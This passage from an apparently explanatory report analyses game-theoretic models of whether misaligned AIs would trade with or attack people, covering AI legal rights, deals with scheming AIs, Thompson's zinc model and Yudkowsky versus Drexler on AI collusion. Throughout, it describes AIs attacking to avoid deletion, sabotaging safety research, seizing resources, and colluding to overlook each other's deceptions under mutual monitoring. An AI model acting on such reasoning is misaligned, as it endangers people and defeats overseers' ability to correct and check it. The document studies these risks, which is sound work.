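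Larger gains from trade make cooperation much easier. In the table, the value of an attack stays at 5,000 while each side's gain from a trade varies.

| Gain per trade | Discount factor must be above | Chance of the relationship ending before the next trade must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9994 | 0.06% |
| 30 | 0.994 | 0.6% |
| 300 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 20% |

Courts may be unable to enforce very large trades, so many small trades would be safer. If the two sides made a trade worth 3 every hour instead of every day, a 0.5% chance of the relationship lasting another year would be enough. The result therefore depends on how much people and the AI can gain from each other in the time they expect to have, compared with what the AI could gain by force, and the model does not determine either quantity.

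The proposed rights could make an AI's future more secure, since an AI that can sue over its destruction is harder to replace. An AI that cares about a goal in the world, such as making paperclips, might also value gains that come after its replacement, provided someone keeps spending its money on paperclips. An AI that cares only about its own experiences or rewards would not value those later gains.

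The model also assumes that an attacker's total payoff is 5,000 however many trades came before, which favours peace. An AI that had already earned 5,100 would therefore lose 100 by attacking. In reality, a successful attacker would probably keep most of its earnings and could also take some of what people had earned. The AI would then compare the attack with future trade alone, so it would have to meet the threshold of 0.9994 in every round. If growing wealth raised the value of an attack to 10,000, the threshold would rise to 0.9997.

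This assumption matters most in the three-round example that Salib and Goldstein use as a proof of concept. Each round of cooperation adds 4 to both sides' payoffs, and attacking a peaceful opponent gives a total of 10. Cooperating three times is worth 12, so both sides do better by keeping the peace. But if the attacker could keep what it had earned, attacking in the last round would be worth 8 + 10 = 18. Both sides would want to attack then and, expecting that, would want to attack a round earlier, and so on back to the first round. Elsewhere they say the peaceful equilibrium requires a game without a fixed end.

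### Peace still depends on trust

Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, it does not guarantee peace. Salib and Goldstein point out that the new game is an assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each can catch only a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best for both, but a hunter who doubts that the other will turn up should hunt a hare instead.

| | People attack | People trade |
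|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

With contract rights, mutual trade is a Nash equilibrium, since neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing. Each side therefore still has reason to attack if it expects the other to.

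How much trust each side needs depends on the value of trade. Call that value V, and suppose the AI thinks people will trade with probability q. Trading is then worth qV to the AI, and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q). Trading is better if

q > 1,000/(V − 4,000)

If V is 5,001, the AI has to be 99.9% sure that people are peaceful before it chooses peace. If V is 6,000, it has to be 50% sure, and if V is 10,000, about 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect rational players to choose peace because they assume trade would be worth far more than war. If it were worth only slightly more, a rumour that the other side was preparing to attack could start a war that neither wanted.

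Salib and Goldstein think the law can provide some of this trust. Granting AIs rights would show that people understand the gains from trade and intend to pursue them. The signal would be more convincing if people granted the rights early, while they could still force AIs to work for nothing, because they would be giving something up. They would in effect be moving first in the stag hunt, before AIs were strong enough to make a move. A long record of honoured contracts could add to the trust.

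Salib and Goldstein argue that we can't rely on the profits of peace to bring it about without a new law, because judges are unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against the written law and companies will not voluntarily give outdated AIs bank accounts. Legal change is slow, so waiting until the rights are urgently needed would be risky.

Their case for acting early contains a tension. They answer the worry that people could never take the rights back by saying that people would unite and override those rights after a serious AI attack. This reassures people, but an AI can predict it too. The more easily people can withdraw the rights after a frightening incident, the less an AI can rely on having them, and it may fear losing everything because of something another AI did.

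### Rights could pay for a later attack

The most serious danger of this plan is that an AI could use its earnings to become strong enough to do without peace. It could buy computing power and data to make itself more capable, or spend its money on weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein give three conditions under which rights would increase the risk:

1. The AI has moderate power when it receives the rights.
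2. It can use the rights to become significantly more powerful.
3. It becomes so powerful that attacking people would cost it little and trading with them would gain it nothing.

They argue that rights are still more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. In their model, an AI of moderate power will almost certainly attack if it has no rights, so rights cannot make an attack more likely and at worst delay it. But a delay can do great harm, because people might have defeated the weaker AI and learned from the experience, while they would have no chance against the stronger one.

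Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI without rights is certain to attack and has a 30% chance of winning. With rights, it keeps the peace unless it becomes far more powerful, in which case it attacks with a 95% chance of winning. Rights make people safer as long as the chance that it becomes that powerful is below 0.3/0.95, or about 32%. If an AI without rights had only a 50% chance of attacking, the limit would fall to about 16%, so the case for rights is much weaker if war is not the default.

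The second and third conditions are also plausible, since money can buy computing power, which is one of the main things that make AIs more capable. So much of the plan's safety depends on restrictions that would come with the rights. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to record how they use computing power and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves.

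Normal fines would be too small to enforce these duties, because an AI that secretly improves itself may not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI get beyond anyone's control. This is sensible in principle, but a court can impose such a penalty only if it discovers the violation before that happens.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a related proposal, in which AIs would run companies called "A-corps". It accepts that an A-corp could give a misaligned AI resources that would otherwise be hard to assemble, but argues that a misaligned AI without legal rights would also look for resources, in ways that are harder to see. Courts could confiscate a misbehaving A-corp's assets and dissolve it. Other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop rogue AIs. A-corps would make an AI's wealth more visible, although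 a clever AI might run a respectable company and still hide other resources.

People could also try to keep up with AIs by giving them more to lose from an attack. Salib and Goldstein note that a global off-switch would not have to be perfect, because even a switch that might work makes attacking riskier. Another possibility is a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if people were about to lose a war. An AI might value those chips far more than people do, in which case losing them would hurt it more than humanity.

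### Can an AI with rights be switched off?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks giving AIs rights would be a huge mistake. *We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* quotes his warning that it "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". The article replies that human rights law has always balanced one group's rights against another's, and that no group has to give up its rights entirely.

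*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) develops this reply. It finds no substantive legal obstacle to an off-switch for AIs with rights, and argues that fair-hearing procedures might even make an off-switch easier to introduce. It mainly defends a temporary off-switch rather than a permanent "kill switch".

In the game, an AI that expects permanent deletion has nothing to lose by attacking first. Expecting a pause and a hearing instead could change that, because the AI could still hope to trade again later. But it would have to believe that the hearing would be fair, even though the people judging it would have their own safety at stake. A truly dangerous misaligned AI should also expect to lose a fair hearing, so the prospect of one would mostly reassure AIs that people could safely switch back on.

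### A stake in everyone's property

Salib and Goldstein's plan works only while people have something that AIs want to buy. They think human work could stay valuable for a long time even if AIs became better at everything, but they accept that the incentive for peace would disappear if human work lost its value.

Guive Assadi has proposed a plan that depends less on human work. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, he says AIs should have the right to earn wages, make contracts and own any kind of property a person can own, including land and shares. He contrasts this with the Salib and Goldstein proposal, in which AIs would still want to employ people for jobs such as maintaining data centres.

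*The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs with property would want to preserve the legal system that protects it. If AIs seized everything people owned, every remaining owner, including the AIs, would have to worry about being next. This could discourage theft even when it would be easy. Companies would also have a stronger commercial reason to align their AIs, because they would have to persuade the AIs to hand over part of their wages to cover the cost of training and running them.

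This argument has the considerable advantage of not requiring AIs to need anything from people. But it assumes that AIs could not agree on a rule that protects their own property and excludes people's. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* observes that people could easily adopt such a rule themselves, by respecting other people's property but not that of AIs. AIs could do the reverse. There are many historical cases in which one group had secure property rights while its members robbed another.

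### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Some researchers want to make deals with misaligned AIs before any change in the law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025, concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects a more capable model to replace it soon. The new model may have different goals, so the old one cannot count on its help and may do better by helping people than by helping a future AI take over.

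People could pay the AI to reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, report security flaws, or explain the signals it uses to collude with other AIs. Because an AI cannot own the payment, Redwood Research suggests donating it to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept the deal. It would then spend the money as the AI wished, as long as this harmed nobody.

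An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could gain. Suppose that without a deal, the early AI has a 1% chance of controlling the future and a later misaligned AI has a 40% chance, which leaves people with 59%. With the early AI's help, the later AI's chance falls to 20% and people's rises to 80%. If people promise the early AI 5% of the resources they would then control, it can expect 4% of the future instead of 1%, and people can expect 76% instead of 59%.

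The AI also has to believe that people will keep their promise. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that they will, its expected share falls from 4% to 0.8%, and it does better by refusing. People could offer more, but Redwood Research warns that an offer that is too generous may be harder to believe. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because it may reveal that it is misaligned and then forget the conversation, while the people remember it.

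*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also lists credibility as a problem, along with several others. An AI company has no authority to promise a share of humanity's future, and it cannot easily verify an AI's promise not to attempt a takeover. If AIs improve very quickly, they may go almost straight from being controllable without a deal to being so powerful that they would not accept one. The article favours deals that both sides can complete soon, since these require little trust, unlike a promise of future wealth. For example, people could pay an AI immediately and irreversibly for evidence of misalignment that they can check on the spot.

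An AI may not know whether an offer is real. Developers can give it false information or train it to hold false beliefs, and they regularly test AIs in invented situations. They also have an obvious reason to use a fake deal to trick a misaligned AI into confessing.

People have made at least one real deal with an AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, so that it would have less reason to deceive them. Some offers included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment suggests that giving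 an AI a legitimate way to object can change its behaviour, but it is weak evidence that paying an AI will make it behave better.

Payment could also encourage scheming. Transformer gives the example of offering $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed against its developers. An AI could scheme, keep the evidence and then sell it. Salib raises the opposite problem, that confessing may be a bad deal for the AI because its developers would probably modify it or stop using it. A confession usually ends the relationship, so it lacks the long series of future trades that keeps both sides honest in his model with Goldstein.

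Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose that AI companies make real offers believable by marking them with an "honest" tag and by compensating AIs they have deceived in safety tests. Companies could still run deceptive tests without the tag. But if they used the tag even once for a fake offer, later AIs that learned of this would have good reason to ignore it.

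## Would a far more powerful AI still have reason to cooperate with people?

Contracts and property rights can keep the peace between people and an AI only while people can hurt the AI or sell it something it wants. An AI far more powerful than humanity might have little to fear from people and little use for their work.

### Peace between unequals

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. He thought this equality made people fight when no government restrained them, because everyone had some hope of winning and a reason to strike first. It also gave them a reason to want peace, because nobody, however strong, could feel safe while the fighting lasted. He concluded that it is rational for each person to give up the freedom to attack others, provided the others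 do the same.

An AI with backup copies in many places and weapons people could not match would not need to strike first out of fear, which removes one of Hobbes's causes of war. But it would not need a peace agreement either, and it could still attack for gain.

A century later, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that common humanity should lead us to treat them gently, but that justice would not bind us and they could own nothing against our will. *Hume on Resentment* notes that such creatures could obey, hand over their possessions and resent their position, but would have no part in the conventions that create rights. If people were the weak creatures, they would have to rely on the AI's humanity, which a misaligned AI may lack.

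### Three levels of power

Salib and Goldstein divide AIs into three groups by power. People can reliably control a low-power AI, however much its goals conflict with theirs. GPT-4 is a low-power AI, since its developers could switch it off at once. A moderate-power AI has some chance of escaping human control or winning a war, but it risks heavy losses if it tries. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity.

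Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights covers only AIs of intermediate power. Low-power AIs pose little danger with or without rights, and a high-power AI would have no reason to care whether people had granted it any. Salib and Goldstein think the intermediate range is very wide and could even include some superintelligences. To disregard the losses from a war, an AI would need weapons that were cheap, deadly to people and harmless to everything it wanted to keep. The weapons would also have to work so fast that people had no time to destroy those things out of spite. Even then, they argue, the AI might lose something valuable by giving up trade.

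That last point offers less protection than it seems to. Under the trade-or-seize inequality, pV − C > T, an AI that is certain to win (p = 1) and would lose nothing (C = 0) attacks whenever what it would gain (V) is worth more than continuing to trade (T). Such an AI would therefore attack even if trade with people were still valuable, as long as the land, metal and energy they use were worth more.

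### Trading with someone who is better at everything

T can stay above zero even if an AI is better than people at every task, because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI and a person can each solve research problems or repair servers:

| | AI, per hour | Person, per hour |
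|---|---|---|
| Research problems solved | 10 | 0.1 |
| Servers repaired | 5 | 1 |

The AI is 100 times better at research and 5 times better at repairs. In an hour it can solve 10 problems or repair 5 servers, so it gives up 2 solved problems for each server it repairs. A person gives up only 0.1. Both sides therefore gain if the AI gives people between 0.1 and 2 solved problems for each server they repair.

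Suppose the AI and people agree to trade one solved problem for each repair, and the AI needs 50 repairs. Doing them itself would take 10 hours, in which it could have solved 100 problems. If it trades, it gives people 50 solved problems and keeps the other 50. People spend 50 hours on the repairs, in which they could have solved 5 problems themselves, and receive 50 solved problems in return.

An AI can copy itself, so it would not run out of working hours as people do. Salib and Goldstein expect it to be limited instead by something like chips or energy. If chips are scarce, the AI has good reason to hire people, because they don't need advanced AI chips to live and it can offer them things it can easily produce, such as a vaccine formula. Their example is an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it always has a better use for its chips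 than looking after server racks, which people could do instead.

They also argue that trade generally becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more capable. In the example, this depends on what the AI gets better at. If it becomes ten times better at research only, it gives up solving 20 problems for each repair it does, so it would offer people much more for repairs. If it becomes ten times better at both tasks, it still gives up only 2 problems per repair. If it improves mainly at repairs, people's work loses value.

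People might also stay better than AIs at a few tasks for longer than expected. Salib and Goldstein suggest that robots may handle delicate objects less well than people do, that some kinds of training data may be hard to obtain, and that AIs trained on human writing might like having people do certain things. They do not expect such advantages to last forever.

### When human work stops paying

Comparative advantage shows that trade can be better than no contact, but it does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn. Suppose a person needs the equivalent of 0.2 solved problems for each hour of work to pay for food, housing and energy. They can easily earn that when the AI pays the equivalent of 1 solved problem per server repaired. But if the AI builds robots that repair a server for the equivalent of 0.05 solved problems, it will no longer pay people more than that. A person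 would then earn more by solving problems, but at 0.1 an hour they would make only half of what they need.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, uses horses to make this objection. The arithmetic of comparative advantage depends on the assumption that everyone's labour continues to exist. Once people had cars, horses could still pull carts, but their work did not always cover the cost of feeding them. The world has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90% fewer.

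People's needs may also compete directly with the AI's. Suppose the AI uses one kilowatt-hour to repair a server, while a person takes an hour to do the same repair and uses five kilowatt-hours of food, heating and transport for each hour of work. If energy limits what the AI can do, hiring the person wastes four kilowatt-hours per server. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion reactors, and then be short of chips instead. That could happen, but people would first have to survive the period when energy was scarce.

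Dealing with people takes time and carries risk. In the original example, the AI gains one solved problem from each repair it pays for. If explaining the job and checking the result takes six minutes, in which the AI could have solved one problem itself, that gain is gone. The AI also gains nothing on average from hiring people if sabotage in one repair out of 200 does damage worth 200 solved problems. A machine that does the job less well but carries no risk of sabotage could be the better choice.

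Even when trade with people is profitable, taking what they have may be more profitable. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans did not always gain more from Native Americans' labour than from their land. Colonists traded extensively with Native Americans, especially for furs and deerskins, but still took most of their land. An AI might likewise buy some things from people and take others.

### Punishment and flight

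Thompson, an economist, models a superintelligence that cares nothing for people and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc. He works through four cases, removing one of people's protections at a time.

In the first case, people are still strong enough to punish theft, for example by fining the AI or cutting off its electricity or internet access. The AI first decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it and take the zinc back. The table lists the AI's payoff first and uses invented numbers that fit Thompson's conditions.

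| | People do nothing | People punish |
|---|---|---|
| AI buys the zinc | 40, 40 | (nothing to punish) |
| AI steals the zinc | 100, −50 | −20, −30 |

The AI gains 100 if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, gains 40 if it buys the zinc, and loses 20 if it steals and is punished. People lose 50 if they let the theft go and 30 if they punish it, so they will punish it. The AI expects this and buys the zinc. If people lost 60 by punishing the theft, they would do better to accept it, and the AI would steal.

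In Thompson's model, the AI trades if people would lose less by punishing a theft than by leaving it unpunished, and if punishment would leave the AI worse off than trade. Thompson notes that people might sensibly tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. His model leaves out people's willingness to punish even when doing so leaves them worse off, but that willingness would not deter an AI too powerful for the punishment to hurt.

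In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs just as strong control neighbouring areas. If it steals everything, people can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The local AI may therefore prefer to skim, which means taking only enough that people stay. Let S be its payoff from stealing everything, T its payoff per round from skimming and s its payoff per round after people have fled. With a discount factor of δ, skimming is at least as good as stealing if

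δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20. If the AI steals, it gains 40 now but loses 40 in every later round, so it skims instead if δ is at least 0.5. It never pays for the zinc, because in this model skimming always earns it more than trading.

Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It requires that people can leave with what makes them productive. An engineer may be able to, but a farmer or the owner of a zinc mine can't take the land. There must also be a rival that treats newcomers better, and the rivals must not agree to take everything.

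### The patient monopolist

In the third case, people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument for why a dictator with secure power may rob people less than a passing bandit would. If the dictator takes everything this year, people will produce little next year, so a dictator who expects to stay in power does better to take a regular share and leave people enough to make work worthwhile. Thompson calls this share a tax, although people get nothing in return for it.

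The same inequality determines whether the AI would tax people instead of stealing from them, except that s is now what the AI gets once people no longer have a reason to produce, or no longer can. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because with backups it has no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to produce more.

How patient the AI has to be depends on what it could do with people's resources without people. In the table, S stays at 100 and T at 60.

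| AI's payoff per round after taking everything (s) | Discount factor must be at least |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.8 |
| 60 or more | No discount factor is high enough |

If machines can run the mines as profitably as taxed people can, even a patient AI has no reason to keep the people. Thompson answers in a footnote that people would still have a comparative advantage in mining zinc, because the AI's computing power would have better uses, such as interstellar engineering. The monopolist's restraint, like trade, therefore depends on the assumption that nothing cheaper can replace people.

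A long-lived AI will not necessarily be patient either. An AI that wants to expand into space may value resources much more now than later, because the first factories can build further factories and a delay would slow down everything that followed.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth case, an overwhelmingly strong AI has only one opportunity to take from people and no stake in what they produce later, so it takes all the zinc they have stockpiled. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to survive, because the AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet. If it wants more, it has to pay before the zinc is produced. Thompson adapts the idea from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

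Suppose trading with people is worth 40 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 30, because it can use its time elsewhere. The AI pays in advance if 40β is at least 30, where β is the weight it gives to a payoff that arrives after the delay, so β must be at least 0.75. A less patient AI ignores people, which leaves them with very little.

Thompson presents this as the bleakest of the four situations, but if the AI pays, people get their highest payoff in the model, more than they get from the taxing monopolist. This is partly because the AI can only trade, steal or walk away. It can't force people to work, although Thompson discusses slavery in his conclusion. A real AI that could seize all the zinc could presumably also threaten the miners. It might also take back its payment after delivery, which the model rules out.

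Withholding output works only if most people take part. Anyone who secretly stockpiled output would give the AI something to steal, and a group that offered to work for less would weaken everyone else's position.

### Ruled and taxed, but not destroyed

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions to hold together:

1. People cannot credibly punish the AI.
2. They have no way to escape to a rival.
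3. The AI is too impatient to care about what they will produce later.

This makes catastrophe look less likely than it is, even within the model. In the second case, an impatient AI steals everything in the first round even though people can flee. That is tolerable if it steals zinc, because people can start again elsewhere, but not if taking the resources kills them.

The argument also needs a condition that is missing from the list, which is that people's future output is worth something to the AI. The four cases depend on it to different degrees:

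| What restrains the AI | What people's output must be worth | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Nothing in future, as long as people can punish | Payment for what they own |
| Rival AIs | Enough that losing people to a rival hurts | Regular losses to one AI or another |
| A monopolist's long-term interest | More than the AI could produce from the same resources without people | Enough to keep them working |
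| Payment in advance | More than the AI's other uses of its time | Payment, or bare subsistence if the AI is impatient |

Only punishment would protect people whose work had become worthless. Even the monopolist's interest would give the AI a reason to keep only productive adults and children who will become productive, not the old or the seriously ill. If a million people could produce all the zinc the AI wanted, it would have no reason to feed billions.

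Thompson counts the monopolist's rule as avoiding catastrophe. He extends the argument to slavery, reasoning that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output, and would avoid torture where it lowered output. But this incentive gives no protection where cruelty is profitable, and slave owners have often used violence to make people work harder.

Thompson's model gives some reason to expect that people would survive, but much less to expect that they would be free. Subjects of a human autocrat can at least hope to outlive the ruler or win over the army, but an AI ruler might never die, and its soldiers could be copies of itself. Permanent rule by a misaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense, even if everyone survived.

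### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky disagrees with people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so big. He argues that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose a little energy by leaving a gap for the Earth, even though the Earth catches only about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his wealth. Yudkowsky says Arnault would refuse unless he had some reason to want you to have the money.

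People could offer to buy the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if the cookie is worth $77 to Arnault, he will not pay that much if he can get the same cookie cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use the sunlight to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same sunlight.

Thompson suggests that people could pay even a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it does them, as a town might pay a factory to pollute less. The worse the harm, the more people would be willing to pay. But if the AI needs nothing from people, they have nothing to offer it, however severe the harm.

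Yudkowsky also doubts that every AI would be content with a modest amount of energy. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that persist with hard problems, and he expects such AIs to pursue their own goals just as persistently. A single ambitious superintelligence would be enough to use the sunlight that all the others had left.

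His argument shows that abundance alone does not protect people. It applies less well to an AI that would have to take the sunlight from someone able to resist. Arnault will not give a stranger $77, but he does not rob strangers of $77 either, because it would not be worth the trouble with the law. If AIs protected people's property to keep their own secure, as Assadi hopes, people could keep the sunlight without having anything to sell. AIs would have more reason to protect people's property if they expected newer AIs to make them obsolete. Similarly, workers let retired people keep their savings because they expect to grow old themselves.

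If AIs did not respect such claims, people could bargain only for as much as the AI would lose by going to war with them. If the AI was certain to win, that might be 1% of the world's resources. An AI would have only the Earth's resources to begin with, and people need a lot of them. Housing everyone as densely as in Bangladesh would take up about 5% of the world's land, and farming currently uses about a third of it. Optimists sometimes argue that even 0.01% of the universe would make everyone rich, but the AI would not have the rest of the universe to share at first.

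### If power grows gradually

The most pessimistic arguments concern an AI that can already defeat everyone. Critics answer that AIs will probably not jump from being easy to control to being unstoppable. If their power grows step by step, there will be a period, perhaps a long one, in which a takeover would be risky and compromise would serve an AI better. A capable AI could become very rich during that period by selling its work. As people became weaker relative to the AI, they would pose less of a threat and it would gain less by getting rid of them.

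This is a good reason to expect some cooperation, but it does not show that cooperation would last. Suppose that what people have is worth 100 to an AI, continued trade is worth 40, and it would lose 20 by attacking. It attacks once its chance of winning exceeds 60%. If that chance is 10% in the first year and rises by 10 percentage points a year, the AI trades for six years, which it could use to prepare, and attacks in the seventh.

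People could also use those years. If they increased the AI's losses from an attack by 10 every year, seizure would be worth −10 to it in each of the first ten years, and it would keep trading. After that, its chance of winning could not rise further, while people could keep improving their defences. Salib and Goldstein also argue, without numbers, that peace depends on the balance between the two sides and not on the AI's power alone. They suggest that people improve their defences and learn skills that complement what AIs do. AIs could help by telling people what work they wanted to buy, and people could see from high prices where human labour was still useful.

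People could struggle to keep up with AI, which could make their skills obsolete within years instead of decades. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the early 2000s, when many Americans struggled to find new work after their jobs moved to China. They hope that new technology, perhaps including links between brains and computers, would help people adapt faster. AIs would have some reason to pay for this technology if it made people more useful to them, but building another machine might be cheaper.

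Gradual growth helps most if many AIs develop together and none can defeat the rest. An AI that considered attacking people would then have to account for the others' response. This would deter it only if the others would oppose the attack instead of joining it.

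## What happens to people when AIs cooperate with one another?

In a 2022 essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals that share a world with humanity. He thinks the natural outcome is that the twenty cooperate and each take a share, leaving people out instead of defending them. If he is right, many AIs would protect people no better than one would, because the AIs would be good at cooperating with each other.

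### Why AIs might leave people out

The argument has three premises:

1. AIs with different goals would still gain by cooperating with each other.
2. They could verify each other's promises, while people could not take part in agreements of that kind.
3. They would lose little by leaving people out.

AIs with different goals can still gain by cooperating against people. Suppose that people are about to switch off two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, and that the two can prevent this only by working together. Each values control of the world's resources at 1 and any other outcome at 0. Both get 0 if they are switched off, but each can expect 0.5 if they take over and toss a coin for control. They would gain nothing from this deal only if each minded the other's victory as much as it valued its own. Winning would then be worth 1 and losing −1, so the coin toss would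 be worth 0, the same as being switched off.

Even a temporary alliance between two AIs is enough to disempower people, so the danger remains even if each AI seeks control of everything and they would be rivals later. A more serious objection is that either AI could instead ally with people against the other.

Yudkowsky argues that people would be poor allies for superintelligences because they cannot make or check the kind of promise such systems would rely on. He expects superintelligences to reach agreements by reasoning about each other's code, as the programs do in a program equilibrium, and people cannot reason reliably about such code. He also points out that if people understood AIs well enough to join these agreements, they would not need several AIs to balance each other. They could negotiate with one, or build one that they knew would cooperate.

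For the same reason, he doubts that people could stay safe by having AIs check each other's work. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples could agree to overlook each other's deceptions and split the gains. Yudkowsky concludes in his MIRI essay that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can "probably behave as a single agent", which would leave people facing something very like a lone optimiser.

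### A bargain among three

A small example with invented numbers shows how better cooperation between AIs could hurt people even if nobody's goals changed. Two AIs and humanity can form groups, and each group can secure a certain amount for its members, whatever the others do.

| Group | Before AIs get better at cooperating | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs and humanity | 300 | 300 |
| The two AIs without humanity | 180 | 280 |
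| One AI and humanity | 150 | 150 |
| Any party alone | 0 | 0 |

The three can get the most by working together, so they have a reason to agree on how to divide the 300. The agreement is stable only if no group could get more by leaving. Game theorists call the set of divisions that meet this condition the core.

At first, the two AIs would leave if they received less than 180 between them, so humanity can get at most 300 − 180 = 120, for example if each AI takes 90. Once the AIs can secure 280 without humanity, humanity can get at most 20. It is as useful to each AI as before, but the two AIs together now lose much less by doing without it.

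The 20 is only an upper limit. If each AI takes 150 and humanity gets nothing, no group can do better by leaving. Humanity and one AI could secure 150 together, which is what that AI already has.

Appealing to fairness would not solve the problem. One standard of fairness, the Shapley value, gives each party what it adds on average across all the orders in which the parties could join. After the improvement, humanity adds nothing if it joins first, 150 if it joins second and 20 if it joins last, which averages about 57. The AIs would then get about 243 between them, but they could get 280 by leaving. Before the improvement, humanity's fair share was 90, and the AIs had no reason to reject it.

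Humanity would do better if each AI needed it more. Suppose humanity and either AI could secure 200 instead of 150, while the two AIs could secure only 180 without humanity. Neither AI could then claim more than 100, because humanity and the other AI would leave and secure 200 together. Humanity would therefore be sure of at least 100.

If the two AIs could secure 280 together and humanity could still secure 200 with either of them, no division would be stable. If the AIs took 140 each, humanity could offer one of them 160 and keep 40. The abandoned AI could then offer its former partner 170 and keep 110, and so on. Humanity has a chance of getting something as long as the bidding continues, but it loses that chance if the AIs can bind themselves to each other before humanity makes an offer.

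The example assumes that better cooperation between AIs leaves the total that all three can secure at 300. If the total also rose to 400, humanity's limit would be 400 − 280 = 120, the same as before. The limit also depends on how much damage humanity could do if the AIs left it out, since that damage would reduce what they could secure on their own.

### Collusion among many different systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the familiar picture of people against machines assumes that AIs will collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he repeats an argument from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that collusion depends on conditions people can influence. The table gives these conditions in general terms.

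| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| It needs only a few systems | It needs many systems |
| It can succeed despite some defectors | One defector can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | The systems differ, or have opposed tasks |
| They can communicate freely | They can communicate only in limited ways |
| They interact repeatedly and see what the others do | They make one-off decisions and see little |
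| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

A plot that needs more AI systems is more likely to be exposed, but only if the systems differ in how they decide. Suppose each system has a 95% chance of going along with a plot, and a single refusal exposes it. If the systems decide independently, a plot that needs two of them has a 90% chance of avoiding exposure. The chance falls to 36% for twenty systems and to less than 1% for a hundred. But a hundred copies that all reason the same way would go along or refuse together, so the chance would still be 95%.

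Drexler claims only that people can organise some groups of AIs so that collusion fails, so an example of a group that would collude does not refute him. He complains that researchers have neglected a promising approach because of vague arguments about clever agents, when ruling it out would take something close to a proof.

Yudkowsky replied that it is a kind of hubris to expect twenty entities much smarter than people to defect against each other when they would all do better by cooperating. He said they might find a way to cooperate that nobody had thought of. He accepted that people might be able to keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asked how those AIs could stop a stronger one from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that AIs with limited roles could help people design, test and build defences in advance, so that whatever stronger AIs then planned would have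 little effect.

Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different kinds of AI. Drexler means systems that answer questions or carry out limited tasks, while Yudkowsky means agents that pursue their own goals in the world. Two highly capable agents that can talk freely meet most of the conditions that make collusion easier, while a large group of specialised systems meets few of them. So Yudkowsky could be right about the first case and Drexler about the second.

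Which case people face depends on what companies build, and companies have commercial reasons to run many copies of their best model. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. Drexler thinks varied systems are also the practical choice, because independent proposals and critics improve the answers. That is a reason to use varied systems for important decisions, but not necessarily for routine work.

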